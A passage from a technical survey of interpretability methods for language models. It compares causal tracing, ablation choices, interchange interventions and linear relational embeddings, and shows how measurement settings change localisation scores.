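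The backups are hard to find because a dormant backup looks like an irrelevant component while the main heads are working. Gong and colleagues prove that the two can have identical activations, gradients and removal effects in the intact model, even though only the backup matters once the main heads are gone. They therefore measure each candidate's effect with the main heads present and again with them removed, and rank candidates by how much the effect grows. In the OR model above, removing B has no effect while A works and an effect of 0.8 once A is gone.

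On the name-completing circuit, this ranking puts a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method tested that uses only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads, chosen to do similar damage, lowered the figure to about 40%, so the method doesn't just pick out heads that react to any disturbance. Its main limitation is that the researcher must already know which heads to remove first.

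Compensation varies too much for a fixed multiplier to correct removal effects for it. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured individual attention heads across ordinary training text and found self-repair in many later layers of several models. The self-repair was imperfect and noisy, and differed from head to head.

### Backups or counterweights

Researchers also disagree about whether other components actually compensate for a removed one. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the apparent repair comes from "counterweights", components that were already opposing the removed one. Removing a component also removes the counterweights' opposition to it, so the output falls by less than expected.

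The experimenters tested this on four instruction-tuned models that judged statements true or false, pairing each statement with one of the opposite truth value. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the total effect, and the experimenters gradually varied the signal in those neurons. On their scale, +1 is the neuron's normal value, −1 is its value on the paired statement, and 0 is halfway between. A backup that switches on when the signal disappears should stay flat and then rise, whereas a counterweight should respond linearly.

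Of the 81 later neurons and similar units they examined, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those opposed the main signal. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the results at two further doses fairly well, with $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. This is good evidence for counterweights in this task. But they had selected units whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so 52 out of 81 isn't an estimate of how common counterweights are in a model. In the name-completing circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same pattern.

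The dose scale also shows why removal effects from different methods may not be comparable. Suppose a neuron has the value 4 on a true statement and −2 on its twin. The neutral point is 1, so setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of −1/3, slightly past neutral. If the values are instead 10 and 8, setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of −9, which is far outside what normally occurs in the model, so the same operation is a much more drastic change.

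Comparing removal with restoration could help separate the two explanations. In the invented example below, the main component adds 2 logits to the right answer. A backup would add 1.4 logits if the main component failed, provided the backup's own input was clean. A counterweight subtracts 1.4 logits whenever the main component is active.

| Second component | Clean run | Main component removed | Corrupted run | Main component restored | Removal effect | Indirect effect |
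|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| Counterweight | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The removal effect is the same in both rows. The indirect effect differs because a backup contributes nothing in the corrupted run, where its inputs are corrupted, so restoring the main component recovers its full 2 logits. A counterweight, however, opposes the restored signal as it does in the clean run. A real network may contain both backups and counterweights, which would make the comparison less clear.

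### Reporting restoration and removal together

A restoration score alone can't show whether a component is the only route to an answer or one of several. Adding a removal score shows this and also identifies components that matter only in combination with others.

| Share recovered by restoring | Share lost by removing | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The answer depends on this component, and its clean value is enough to bring the answer back |
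| High | Low | Other components can also supply the answer, either normally or as backups |
| Low | High | The component is needed, but only works together with others |
| Low | Low | The component may be irrelevant, or the tests may have missed it |

*Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) recommends building circuits from both kinds of intervention, because corruption alone misses OR gates and restoration alone misses AND gates. The zeroing check in the masked diffusion study is a partial example of using both for facts, but it compared only the ranking of the layers, not the sizes of the effects.

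Low scores on both the restoration and removal tests are weak evidence that a component is irrelevant. Suppose a model's answer depends only on three components, at least two of which must work. Restoring one in a corrupted run recovers nothing because the other two are still corrupted, and removing one from a clean run changes nothing because the other two still work. All three components therefore score zero on both tests. A dormant backup also scores zero on both, since its clean value contains no useful signal to restore or remove. Finding these cases requires intervening on several components at once.

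*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets a higher standard for a circuit. Restoring the circuit should bring the behaviour back, and ablating it should destroy the behaviour. A simpler replacement should preserve the behaviour, and the results should carry over to new examples. Researchers have separate tests for whether a circuit is complete and whether it contains anything unnecessary.

### Interchange interventions

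Restoration and removal show that a component affects the answer, but they provide little evidence about what information it contains. An interchange intervention can test a specific hypothesis about that information by running the model on a base prompt and overwriting one activation with its value from a source prompt. Restoration is a special case, with the corrupted prompt as the base and the clean prompt as the source.

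A hidden state from the source prompt "The Louvre is in the country of" can replace the corresponding state in the base prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of". If the state identifies the landmark, the model should output "Paris", because the base prompt still ends in "the city of". If the state already contains the finished answer, the model should output "France". If the state is irrelevant, the output should remain "Rome". Ordinary causal tracing can't separate the first two possibilities, because restoring a clean state would bring back "Seattle" whether the state identifies the Space Needle or already contains "Seattle".

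*Causal Abstraction* (2023) provides the general theory. A researcher writes the hypothesis as a small algorithm with named variables, such as "landmark" and "relation", and states which part of the network corresponds to each variable. Making the same replacement in the algorithm gives the predicted answer. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of $N$ base and source pairs for which the network's output matches the prediction:

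$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\,y(b_i;\; h \leftarrow h(s_i)) = \hat{y}(b_i, s_i)\,\big]$$

Here $y$ is the network's answer to base prompt $b_i$ after $h$ takes its value from source prompt $s_i$, and $\hat{y}$ is the algorithm's answer. The term in brackets is 1 when the two answers match and 0 otherwise.

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) gives an example of why correct answers aren't enough to show that a network works the way a proposed algorithm does. A small network takes two true-or-false inputs and is right on all four combinations. The proposed algorithm has two intermediate variables, and there are 16 ordered pairs of inputs for each, which makes 32 replacements. The network and the algorithm disagree on six of them, so the accuracy is 26/32, or 81.25%.

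That 81.25% is less impressive than it may look, because many replacements shouldn't change the output. If the predicted answer equals the base prompt's original answer in 40% of the pairs, replacing an irrelevant activation scores 40%. The faithfulness formula uses the corrupted run as its zero point, but accuracy has no equivalent, so a reader needs to know what an irrelevant site would score. Accuracy also records only whether the top answer matches. A replacement that raises the probability of "Paris" from 0.01 to 0.45 fails if "Rome" remains at 0.46.

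Replacing a whole hidden state can be too coarse, since one state may contain several pieces of information in overlapping groups of neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) therefore rotates the state into a new set of coordinates, replaces only some of them, and rotates it back. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applies this kind of replacement to Alpaca, a much larger language model. Papers that compare localisation methods on shared tasks also use interchange interventions.

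Here too, papers use different names for similar tests. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) calls interchange intervention accuracy its "faithfulness metric", while the best-known paper to report faithfulness and causality as a pair uses a closely related replacement test to measure causality.

### Linear relational embeddings

That paper is by Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*. They asked whether a single linear map could stand in for everything a model does between representing a subject and producing the answer. For "Miles Davis plays the", let $\mathbf{s}$ be the hidden state at the last token of "Miles Davis" in some middle layer, and let $\mathbf{o}$ be the final hidden state, from which the model predicts "trumpet". Many non-linear layers lie between the two.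 The linear relational embedding (LRE) replaces them with

$$\text{LRE}(\mathbf{s}) = \beta W \mathbf{s} + b$$

The matrix $W$ describes how small changes in $\mathbf{s}$ change $\mathbf{o}$. Hernandez and colleagues computed these rates of change directly from the model for eight example facts of the same relation and averaged them, which also gave the constant $b$. The averaged matrix underestimates how strongly $\mathbf{o}$ responds to $\mathbf{s}$, so they multiplied it by a constant $\beta$, set to 2.25 for GPT-J.

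Their faithfulness metric is the share of new subjects for which the linear map and the full model give the same top answer. If the map turns the state for another musician into "guitar" and the model also outputs "guitar", that counts as a success. The metric compares the map's answer with the model's prediction rather than with the truth, although they tested only facts that the model gets right.

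Their causality runs the map backwards. To make the model say "guitar" for Miles Davis, they take the final state $\mathbf{o}'$ that the model produces for a guitarist, Cat Stevens, and calculate what change to the subject's state should produce it:

$$\Delta\mathbf{s} = W^{\dagger}(\mathbf{o}' - \mathbf{o})$$

Here $W^{\dagger}$ is an approximate inverse of $W$ that ignores the directions in which $W$ has little effect, because an exact inverse would magnify the noise in them. They add $\Delta\mathbf{s}$ to the state for Miles Davis and let the rest of the model run. The edit succeeds if "guitar" becomes the top answer. As an upper bound, they insert the actual state for Cat Stevens instead, which is an ordinary interchange intervention. For the relations they plotted, the edits calculated from the map perform about as well as inserting the actual state across layers.

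The study covered 47 relations, including facts, common-sense knowledge, word forms and social biases. In GPT-J, faithfulness averaged 0.59 and causality averaged 0.81, with large differences between relations.

| Relation | Faithfulness | Causality |
|---|---|---|
| Country to capital city | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Country to currency | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| Person to instrument | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Star to constellation | 0.41 | 0.27 |
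| Person to father | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| Company to CEO | 0.06 | 0.31 |

GPT-J correctly names the CEOs of dozens of companies, but no linear method tested reproduced more than 6% of its answers. The model must retrieve those names in a way that one linear map from one layer can't capture.

Causality was higher than faithfulness for all but two of the relations scored in GPT-J. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that an imperfect linear approximation can still be good enough for an edit. This is plausible because the faithfulness test needs the map to produce the right answer by itself, whereas after an edit, the model's later layers do the decoding. The constant $b$ also drops out of the edit, so errors in it don't affect it. The researchers also chose the layer and the form of the inverse that gave the highest causality for each relation.

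The two scores are correlated across relations, with $R = 0.85$ in GPT-2 XL, 0.83 in LLaMA-13B and 0.84 in GPT-J. Some of this agreement comes from tuning, because Hernandez and colleagues chose $\beta$ to make the two metrics agree as closely as possible. In GPT-J, the correlation ranged from 0.30 to 0.84 depending on $\beta$. When they picked the other settings to maximise faithfulness instead of causality, it fell to 0.74. That is still substantial, so relations with a good linear approximation do tend to be easier to edit, but the scores aren't interchangeable, as the row for currencies shows.

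A faithfulness of 0.59 means that the map matched the model's top answer for 59% of subjects. If the model gives "trumpet" a probability of 0.9 and the map gives it 0.3, that counts as a full success as long as "trumpet" comes first in both. A causality of 0.81 means that 81% of edits produced the intended answer. It doesn't measure how much the original answer depended on the edited state. Neither score is the fraction of a lost probability that was restored, because there is no corrupted run and so no total effect to divide by. The correlation between the two scores therefore isn't evidence that causal tracing's restoration and removal scores agree.

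### Linear decodability without the relation

In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) argue that much of the difference between relations in the table above comes from how the model represents the subjects, rather than from how linear the relations are. They built a readout, the entity lens, from the neutral prompt "{} is known for", filled in with subjects of the same type, such as countries. It uses no information about the relation or its possible answers. They then checked how highly this readout ranked the answer the model gives when asked about the relation.

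Across 28 relations in OLMo-3-7B, the lens score had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the faithfulness of the linear map. This suggests that a linear map works well when the answer is already prominent in the subject's representation. For example, "Paris" may be prominent in the representation of "France", but the name of someone's father usually isn't prominent in the representation of that person.

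In another experiment that supports this reading, the researchers split the linear map into a part that depends on the subject and a part that is constant for the relation. They tested the map for capitals on 22 countries whose capital isn't their largest city, and its output was correct for 12. It was still correct for 12 when they replaced its subject part with the one from the map for largest cities. The subject part seems to supply general information about the country, and the constant part selects the attribute that matches the relation.

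The correlation was weaker in six other models, ranging from 0.43 to 0.69, and was lowest in GPT-J, the main model in the original study. In three of those models, including GPT-J, simply decoding the subject's hidden state with the model's own output matrix predicted faithfulness at least as well. The evidence is also correlational, and Rohweder and colleagues chose the settings for their linear maps using the same subjects they scored.

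Their work also exposes a problem with the success rates. Both studies count an answer as correct if its first token matches. In the relation between people and their universities, 29 of the 69 possible answers begin with "University", and OLMo gives that token for 54 of the 91 people. A linear map that always produced "University" would score 59% without distinguishing one person from another.

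## Experiments that change how the scores are measured

A tracing score depends on both the model and the experimenter's choices: how to corrupt the prompt, how to measure the answer, how many layers to restore, and what to substitute for a removed activation. Several studies have kept the model fixed and changed only these choices, and the scores often changed a lot.

### Noise or a different subject

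Causal tracing corrupts a prompt by adding noise to its subject. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares this with swapping in another real subject, which is called symmetric token replacement. For example, "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" becomes "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of", and the answer changes from "Paris" to "Kyoto". Zhang and Nanda built 145 pairs from Meng and colleagues' facts, with the same number of tokens in both prompts, and ran each pair in both directions. In GPT-2 XL, they restored five adjacent MLP layers at the last subject token, once after adding noise and once after replacing the subject.

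The trace had the familiar peak around layer 16 when noise was added to the subject, but the peak nearly vanished when the subject was replaced with another. Across window sizes, the noise peak was two to five times as high as the replacement peak. Measuring the effect in probability or in logit difference changed this little.

Meng and colleagues had reported that their results were robust to the noise settings. Both findings can be true, because Meng and colleagues varied the noise, while Zhang and Nanda compared noise with a different kind of corruption. A result can hold for every reasonable kind of noise but change when the corruption method does.

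One reason the two methods might give different results is that they remove different information. Strong noise hides both which landmark the prompt is about and the fact that it is about a landmark. Replacing the Eiffel Tower with Kinkakuji Temple hides only which landmark it is, because the new subject is a landmark too. The score for a state restored after noise therefore reflects the return of general information as well as the specific fact. Another possible reason is that the new subject has its own answer, so the restored state has to outweigh a coherent signal for "Kyoto". Zhang and Nanda didn't test either explanation.

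One concern is that noisy embeddings never occur in training, so the model may not behave normally when it gets them. Evidence for this comes from the name-completing circuit in GPT-2 small. On ordinary prompts such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the name mover heads give "Mary" 0.58 of their attention on average. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" swaps the roles of the two names, but the heads otherwise behave as before. Adding noise to the second "John" makes the heads split their attention between the names, 0.26 to 0.21. Restoring the heads that steer the name movers recovers 104% of the logit difference after a replacement, but only 49% after noise.

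This is good evidence that noise disrupts the mechanism in that task. But it doesn't explain the result for facts, because noise made restoring those heads less effective, whereas it made restoring MLPs look more effective on facts. On arithmetic in GPT-J, replacing the numbers gave peaks up to four times as sharp as noise did for addition and subtraction, but the two methods nearly agreed on multiplication, so no fixed factor converts scores from one kind of corruption into scores from the other.

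In GPT-2 small, the choice between noise and replacement can also change which components a trace identifies. In one task, the model must complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a later year. Mostly different attention heads stood out under noise than under replacement, and the replacement results matched earlier circuit studies much better.

Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing the subject with a comparable one that has the same number of tokens, and using noise only when no such subject exists.

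The results also depend on which words are corrupted. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted only the second "John", no combination of method and metric found all three name movers, but nearly every combination did when they corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" instead. Changing the second "John" alters which name is correct but leaves the names themselves in place, so the trace follows different information. For facts, the subject is the obvious target, but a prompt such as "The capital of France is" also contains a relation, and corrupting "capital" could highlight different components.

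### Probability or logit difference

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, and the model's logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 after a restoration. A logit difference of $d$ then gives the right answer a probability of $1/(1+e^{-d})$.

| Run | Logit difference | Probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4 | 0.982 |
| Corrupted | −2 | 0.119 |
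| Restored | 1 | 0.731 |
| Share recovered | 50% | 71% |

The restoration is the same in both columns, but the curve that turns logits into probabilities is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. Recovering the first 3 logits, from −2 to 1, restores 71% of the lost probability, while recovering the next 3, from 1 to 4, restores the remaining 29%.

The lower limit on scores in probability also hides components that work against the right answer. Here the limit is about −14%, while a component that lowered the logit difference from −2 to −8 would score −100% in logits. Zhang and Nanda found this problem in GPT-2 small, where two attention heads are known to work against the correct name. The correct name had a probability of only 0.03 after the second name was replaced, so no head could score below −0.03. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as important if its effect was at least two standard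 deviations from the mean, which put the lower cut-off at −0.027. One of the two heads scored −0.022 and so didn't count as important, but both did when they measured effects by logit difference.

In causal traces of factual recall, the choice of metric affects how strongly the last subject token stands out. Zhang and Nanda measured this by summing the effects over all layers at that token and dividing by the sum for the middle subject tokens.

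| Corruption | Ratio in probability | Ratio in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

When the corruption is noise and the metric is the logit difference, the middle tokens have the larger total. This weakens one of the best-known findings from causal tracing, the special role of the last subject token. The finding still partly holds, because the highest peak at a single layer can still be at that token, but measuring in probability makes it look sharper. When the corrupted probability is close to zero, small logit gains barely change the probability, while large ones raise it disproportionately. In the two-answer case, moving the logit difference from −4 to −3 adds 0.03 to the probability, while moving it three times as far, from −4 to −1, adds 0.25, more than eight times as much.

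Zhang and Nanda prefer the logit difference, which also cancels out components that raise both answers equally, such as a head that raises the logit of every name. But it needs a wrong answer for comparison. Replacing the subject supplies one ("Kyoto"), but adding noise doesn't, so for noise they used the wrong answer from the matching pair. The logit difference between "Paris" and "Kyoto" also doesn't account for the model's other possible outputs, so the score can be high even if a restoration makes the model output "France".

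### One layer or several

Meng and colleagues restored ten MLP layers together because restoring single layers had little effect. Restoring a window of layers can show their combined effect without inflating it if the layers' contributions add up. To test whether they do, Zhang and Nanda restored the layers one at a time, summed the individual effects over the same windows, and compared each sum with the effect of restoring the whole window at once.

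Meng and colleagues used noise as the corruption and probability as the metric. With these settings, the joint peak was 1.40 times the summed peak for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. With other combinations of corruption and metric, the joint peak was typically at least 20% higher than the summed peak. The single-layer peak, at layer 15, was weak.

So part of a window's score comes from restoring its layers together, not from any one layer. The layers may compute something together that none can compute alone. Alternatively, restoring the whole window may keep corrupted information from re-entering between its layers, since later MLPs still process a noisy state when only one MLP output is restored. The first explanation would be part of how the model recalls facts and the second a side effect of the method, but the comparison can't distinguish them. Zhang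 and Nanda advise starting with single layers and using windows only when the individual effects are small.

### Why 87% isn't a fixed property of a circuit

Researchers face similar choices when they isolate a circuit. To get their score of 87% for the name-completing circuit, Wang and colleagues ablated each head outside the circuit by replacing its output with its average over sentences containing three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". They computed the averages separately for each token position, from about seven sentences per template. They also ablated the circuit's own heads at positions where the circuit gives them no role. Miller and colleagues reran the test with other settings.

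| Change to the test | Effect on the circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate individual connections instead of whole heads | Substantially higher |
| Insert values from one other sentence instead of an average | Lower |
| Ablate at every token position without distinguishing between them | Lower |
| Average over more sentences | Higher |

Some combinations scored above 100% or below 0%. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections at the token positions given by the circuit, the median was well over 100%. This is awkward because Wang and colleagues described their circuit as connections at particular positions, so this version tests their proposal most directly.

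A small example illustrates the first row of the table. Suppose a circuit consists of two connections, from A to B and from B to D. Ablating by component keeps A, B and D working, so it also keeps any direct connection from A to D, even though the circuit doesn't include it. Ablating by connection removes that direct connection. If the direct connection lowers the score of the right answer, ablating by connection gives the higher result.

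The results in the second and fourth rows may share a cause. An average over a few sentences still carries traces of the names in those sentences, so it resembles a value from a single sentence. These traces fade as the average covers more sentences. This would explain why the score rises both when averages replace single values and when the averages cover more sentences.

Miller and colleagues also tested a circuit for a factual task, in which Pythia 2.8B recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Replacing everything in the model with averages left its accuracy at about 33%, the same as guessing. Using values from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport instead reduced it to 0%, because those values carry a wrong answer. The circuit also scored 0% with these values, but much higher with averages. This doesn't refute the original work on the circuit, which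 aimed to find where the model recalls the sport, not to reproduce its full behaviour. But it shows that a score for factual recall can change greatly when only the replacement values change.

Miller and colleagues respond to the inconsistency by arguing that each ablation tests the circuit on a different task. Setting activations to zero removes everything they contain, including the information that the next word should be a name. The circuit then has to determine that a name is needed as well as select the right one. Replacing activations with their averages over similar sentences preserves that information, so the circuit only has to select the right name.

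Miller and colleagues demonstrate this on a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". The model uses one of its connections only for the positions of the characters. Positions are the same in every prompt, so inserting a value from another prompt changes nothing, and the connection is left out of the circuit. Setting the value to zero removes the positions, so under that test the connection is part of the circuit. Three automated search methods had failed to recover the circuit defined by zeroing. After the researchers changed all three to ablate connections, the methods perfectly recovered the circuit defined by inserted values.

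The reply is convincing for the choice between zeros and averages, since a researcher can decide whether predicting a name is part of the task. It is less convincing for the number of sentences in the average. Nobody has a question that requires seven sentences rather than a hundred, so a score that depends on this number contains some noise from the method. Even where two tests do answer different questions, a reader can't tell from a figure of 87% alone which question it answers.

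### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, try to reduce this dependence by choosing the replacement value in a principled way. They distinguish deletion from spoofing. Deletion is the loss of the component's information about the prompt, and it is the only part of the damage that measures the component's importance. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement value itself, which may carry information about a different prompt or contradict information elsewhere in the model. The athlete prompts above involve spoofing because the inserted values encode "baseball" when the answer is "football".

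To limit spoofing, they replace component $A$ with the constant that does the least harm:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[L\big(M_{A\leftarrow a}(x),\, M(x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $M(x)$ is the model's normal output on prompt $x$, $M_{A\leftarrow a}(x)$ is its output when $A$ is set to $a$, and $L$ measures how far apart the two outputs are. There is no formula for $a^*$, so Li and Janson start from the component's average value and improve it by gradient descent.

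No replacement chosen without looking at the prompt can do less expected damage than the best constant. A random replacement is a mixture of constants, so its expected damage is an average of theirs, and an average can't be lower than the smallest value in it. Since the best constant also carries no information about the individual prompt, any extra damage from using zeros, averages or random values must come from spoofing.

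In the name-completing task, spoofing accounted for most of the measured damage. For the median attention head or MLP in GPT-2 small, optimal ablation did 33% as much damage as replacing the component's value with its average, 18% as much as inserting a value from a random prompt, and 11% as much as setting the value to zero. Its ranking of components was also the closest to that of counterfactual ablation, which inserts a value from a carefully matched prompt. The rank correlation was 0.91, compared with 0.59 for zeroing.

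Optimal ablation also made a circuit that researchers had found by hand look better. Under other ablations, an algorithm could find circuits for this task with fewer connections and about 85% less error than the manual circuit. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less error. Li and Janson argue that this supports their method because careful manual work had probably found the right components, but that argument would be circular for anyone who doubts the manual circuit.

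To trace facts, Li and Janson replaced the subject's token embeddings with a trained constant instead of corrupting them with noise. They trained the constant so that restoring the component under test would recover as much of the clean answer as possible. They trained on 60% of a set of facts that GPT-2 XL gets right and compared the constant with noise on the rest. The table shows the share of the clean answer recovered by restoring five attention layers at the last token of the prompt.

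| Attention windows | Noise | Trained constant |
|---|---|---|
| Best window (layers 30 to 34 for the constant) | 20.2% | 42.6% |
| Average of windows centred on layers 15 to 23 | 7.0% | 1.7% |

With noise, the best window recovered about three times as much as the middle layers, and with the trained constant it recovered 25 times as much. The constant also made the effects of some single layers visible, with layers 30, 32 and 34 each recovering more than 8% by themselves.

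The constant is trained partly to raise the peak, so the 42.6% alone would be weak evidence. The low scores in the middle layers are better evidence, because Li and Janson optimised the constant for those windows as well and the scores there were still close to zero. A small total effect can't explain the higher peak, since the constant reduced the average probability of the right answer from 30.6% to 8.7%, while noise reduced it only to 12.3%. However, Li and Janson gave no credit when a restoration raised a prompt's probability above its clean value, so their figures aren't directly comparable with those of Meng and colleagues.

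Training the constant doesn't remove every objection to noise, because a subject made of identical trained vectors is also something the model never saw in training. The method relies on the optimisation to find a value that the later layers can handle. Researchers also still have to decide which question to ask. In the name-completing task, the best constant may well lead the model to predict a name, as averages do and zeros don't.

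### Variation between facts and phrasings

Traces differ from fact to fact even when every setting is fixed. In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined the individual traces behind the standard picture of an early MLP site and a late attention site. They first traced grammatical agreement, such as whether a plural subject is followed by "are" or "is", and could not tell the two sites apart. They report that many traces of facts also lack this division, and that the same is true of average effects.

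They conclude that the division of labour between MLPs and attention is less stable than Meng and colleagues proposed. Because they say "many" rather than giving a proportion, the result shows that exceptions exist but not how common they are. The result is consistent with the variation between prompts in Meng and colleagues' own traces.

Traces can also differ between phrasings of the same fact, which is harder to reconcile with the idea that the fact is stored in one place. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) present a tool for tracing and editing facts, and use it on GPT-2 XL to find the layer where the trace peaks for each of several prompts.

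| Prompt | Expected answer | Peak layer |
|---|---|---|
| "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of" | Paris | 16 |
| "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" | Paris | 12 |
| "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in" | Paris | 20 |
| "The Space Needle is located in downtown" | Seattle | 18 |
| "You can find the Space Needle in downtown" | Seattle | 14 |
| "In the downtown district you will spot the iconic Space Needle of" | Seattle | 14 |

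An eight-layer shift in the peak between phrasings of the Eiffel Tower fact is evidence against the fact residing in one layer, but the peak layer is a crude summary. If recovery is 0.30 at layer 12, 0.31 at layer 16 and 0.30 at layer 20, a small disturbance could move the peak from layer 12 to layer 20. Windows make the location even less precise. With ten-layer windows like those of Meng and colleagues, the windows for peaks at layers 12, 16 and 20 would all include layers 16 and 17. Comparing the full curves would show whether the recovery itself had moved.

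The prompt's wording can also contribute directly to the answer. In the first two Space Needle prompts, "Seattle" was among the top ten candidates by layer 3, well before the trace peaked. Benz and colleagues attribute this to an association between "downtown" and "Seattle", because "Seattle" no longer appeared that early in the third prompt, where "downtown" comes at the start. They present these examples as case studies and call for a larger investigation. They also note that the peaks tended to fall in a similar region of the model, so the examples are stronger evidence against locating a fact in a single layer than against locating it in the middle layers.

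### Fixed heads under different replacement rules

In most of these experiments, changing the settings can change both the scores and which components look important. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, an audit from October 2026, separates the two effects by choosing sets of attention heads once and then changing the test. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) gave Pythia-410M prompts of 200 symbols, each B or C, and measured whether the model was more likely to continue with "various" or "successful", neither of which is correct. They searched for small sets of heads that account for the shift in this preference when the number of Bs rises from 50 to 150.

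The researchers chose a separate set of heads for each ordering of the symbols and scored each set in two ways. The removal score is the share of the shift that disappears when they ablate the heads. The recovery score measures how closely they can reproduce the shift by setting the heads' outputs to their averages from the other count. Unlike faithfulness as defined earlier, it falls when the reproduced shift is larger than the original. The table gives each set's lowest scores across eight replacement rules.

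| Order of the symbols | Lowest removal score | Lowest recovery score |
|---|---|---|
| Bs first | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Cs first | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Alternating | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Random | 0.71 | 0.68 |

The search targets were 0.85 for removal and 0.70 for recovery. Every ordering misses the removal target under at least one rule, so any claim that a set passes would depend on the rule. But the effect remains under every rule. Random sets from the same layers scored below 0.1 on both measures in the main experiment, which used a separate configuration.

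Changing the prompts or the answers lowered the scores more. When Li and colleagues tested eight heads chosen for one ordering on another, recovery ranged from 0.89 to −0.84. Heads chosen for the answer pair "various" and "successful" had a removal score of 0.77 for "yes" and "no", but only 0.38 for "cat" and "dog". The fixed sets of heads met both targets in 6% of the 1,024 combinations of ordering and answer pair tested.

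For these heads, the replacement rule mattered less than the prompts. But the experiment used one small model and an artificial task, and the researchers picked the heads for their strong effects, which may be more robust than weak ones. The result may not hold for facts, where changing the corruption alone can shrink a peak to a fifth of its height.

### Variance in the search for circuits

When an algorithm chooses the circuit, the settings affect the circuit's contents as well as its score. Researchers usually compare two circuits by their Jaccard index, the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The index ranges from 0 for circuits that share no connections to 1 for identical circuits.

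*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) tests search methods that use gradients to estimate each connection's importance. On the task with years in a Llama-Instruct model, it changes how the search combines estimates from different prompts (the median instead of the sum) and which values replace the original activations. The Jaccard index with the median circuit fell to 0.086. At that level, two circuits with 200 connections each would share only about 32. On the name-completing task, two variants of the search overlapped by 0.071. The study concludes that the variants pick up different artefacts of noisy estimates rather than converging on one circuit.

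The choice of examples also affects which circuit a search finds. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) draws four samples of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and runs the search separately on each. It covers three tasks and four models, the largest with 2.8 billion parameters. A standard gradient-based search returns noticeably different circuits for different samples. A modified search called CEAP returns more similar circuits, which match the full model's behaviour about as well as those from the standard search. The study also finds that different sentence templates activate distinct circuits, and recommends a separate search for each template. A circuit found on a mixture of templates may describe none of them well.

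If two searches return different circuits that both match the model, a high faithfulness score shows that each circuit is sufficient, not that either is the mechanism. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varies eight choices in the search, using only settings from published work, and measures how much the resulting circuits differ. Their instability is 0.27, compared with 0.42 for random circuits of the same size, so the circuits still contain real information. But they also differ in what they do, with agreement hardly above chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.015). The paper's evidence comes from one model and one task, and Zhang and Nanda tested no model larger than 6 billion parameters, so it is unclear how much of this variation persists in much larger models.

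### Settings that a report should state

Miller and colleagues compared the ablation methods of seven well-known papers and found that no two were the same. A score is therefore reproducible only if its report includes the settings below. The last row applies when an algorithm chose the components.

| Setting | Details to give |
|---|---|
| Model and prompts | The exact model, the templates, the number of prompts and the rule for selecting them |
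| Corruption | The corrupted tokens, with the strength and number of draws of noise or the list of replacement subjects |
| Components | Hidden states, layers, heads, neurons or connections, with their token positions and the number of layers restored together |
| Direction | Restoring in a corrupted run or removing from a clean one, and whether the intervention affects the chosen components or everything else |
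| Replacement values | Zeros, values from another prompt, a trained constant, or an average and the number of prompts behind it |
| Output | Probability, a logit difference with its wrong answer, or a distance between distributions |
| Calculation | The zero point, any clipping, whether averaging comes before or after division, and the spread across prompts |
| Search | The algorithm, the size limit or threshold, and the random seed |

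Li and Janson replace the subject's embeddings in GPT-2 XL with a trained constant, then restore the outputs of attention layers 30 to 34 together at the last token. On held-out facts that the model gets right, this recovers 42.6% of the lost probability. They clip overshoots for each prompt and average the recovered and lost probabilities across prompts before dividing. With noise instead of the constant, the best window of the same size recovers 20.2%.

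## Comparisons of localisation methods

A localisation method is any procedure that ranks or selects components as responsible for a behaviour or a fact. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts these methods into six families, including those that intervene on activations, follow gradients or train probes. The methods' raw outputs aren't comparable, since an intervention yields a change in probability and a probe yields a classifier's accuracy.

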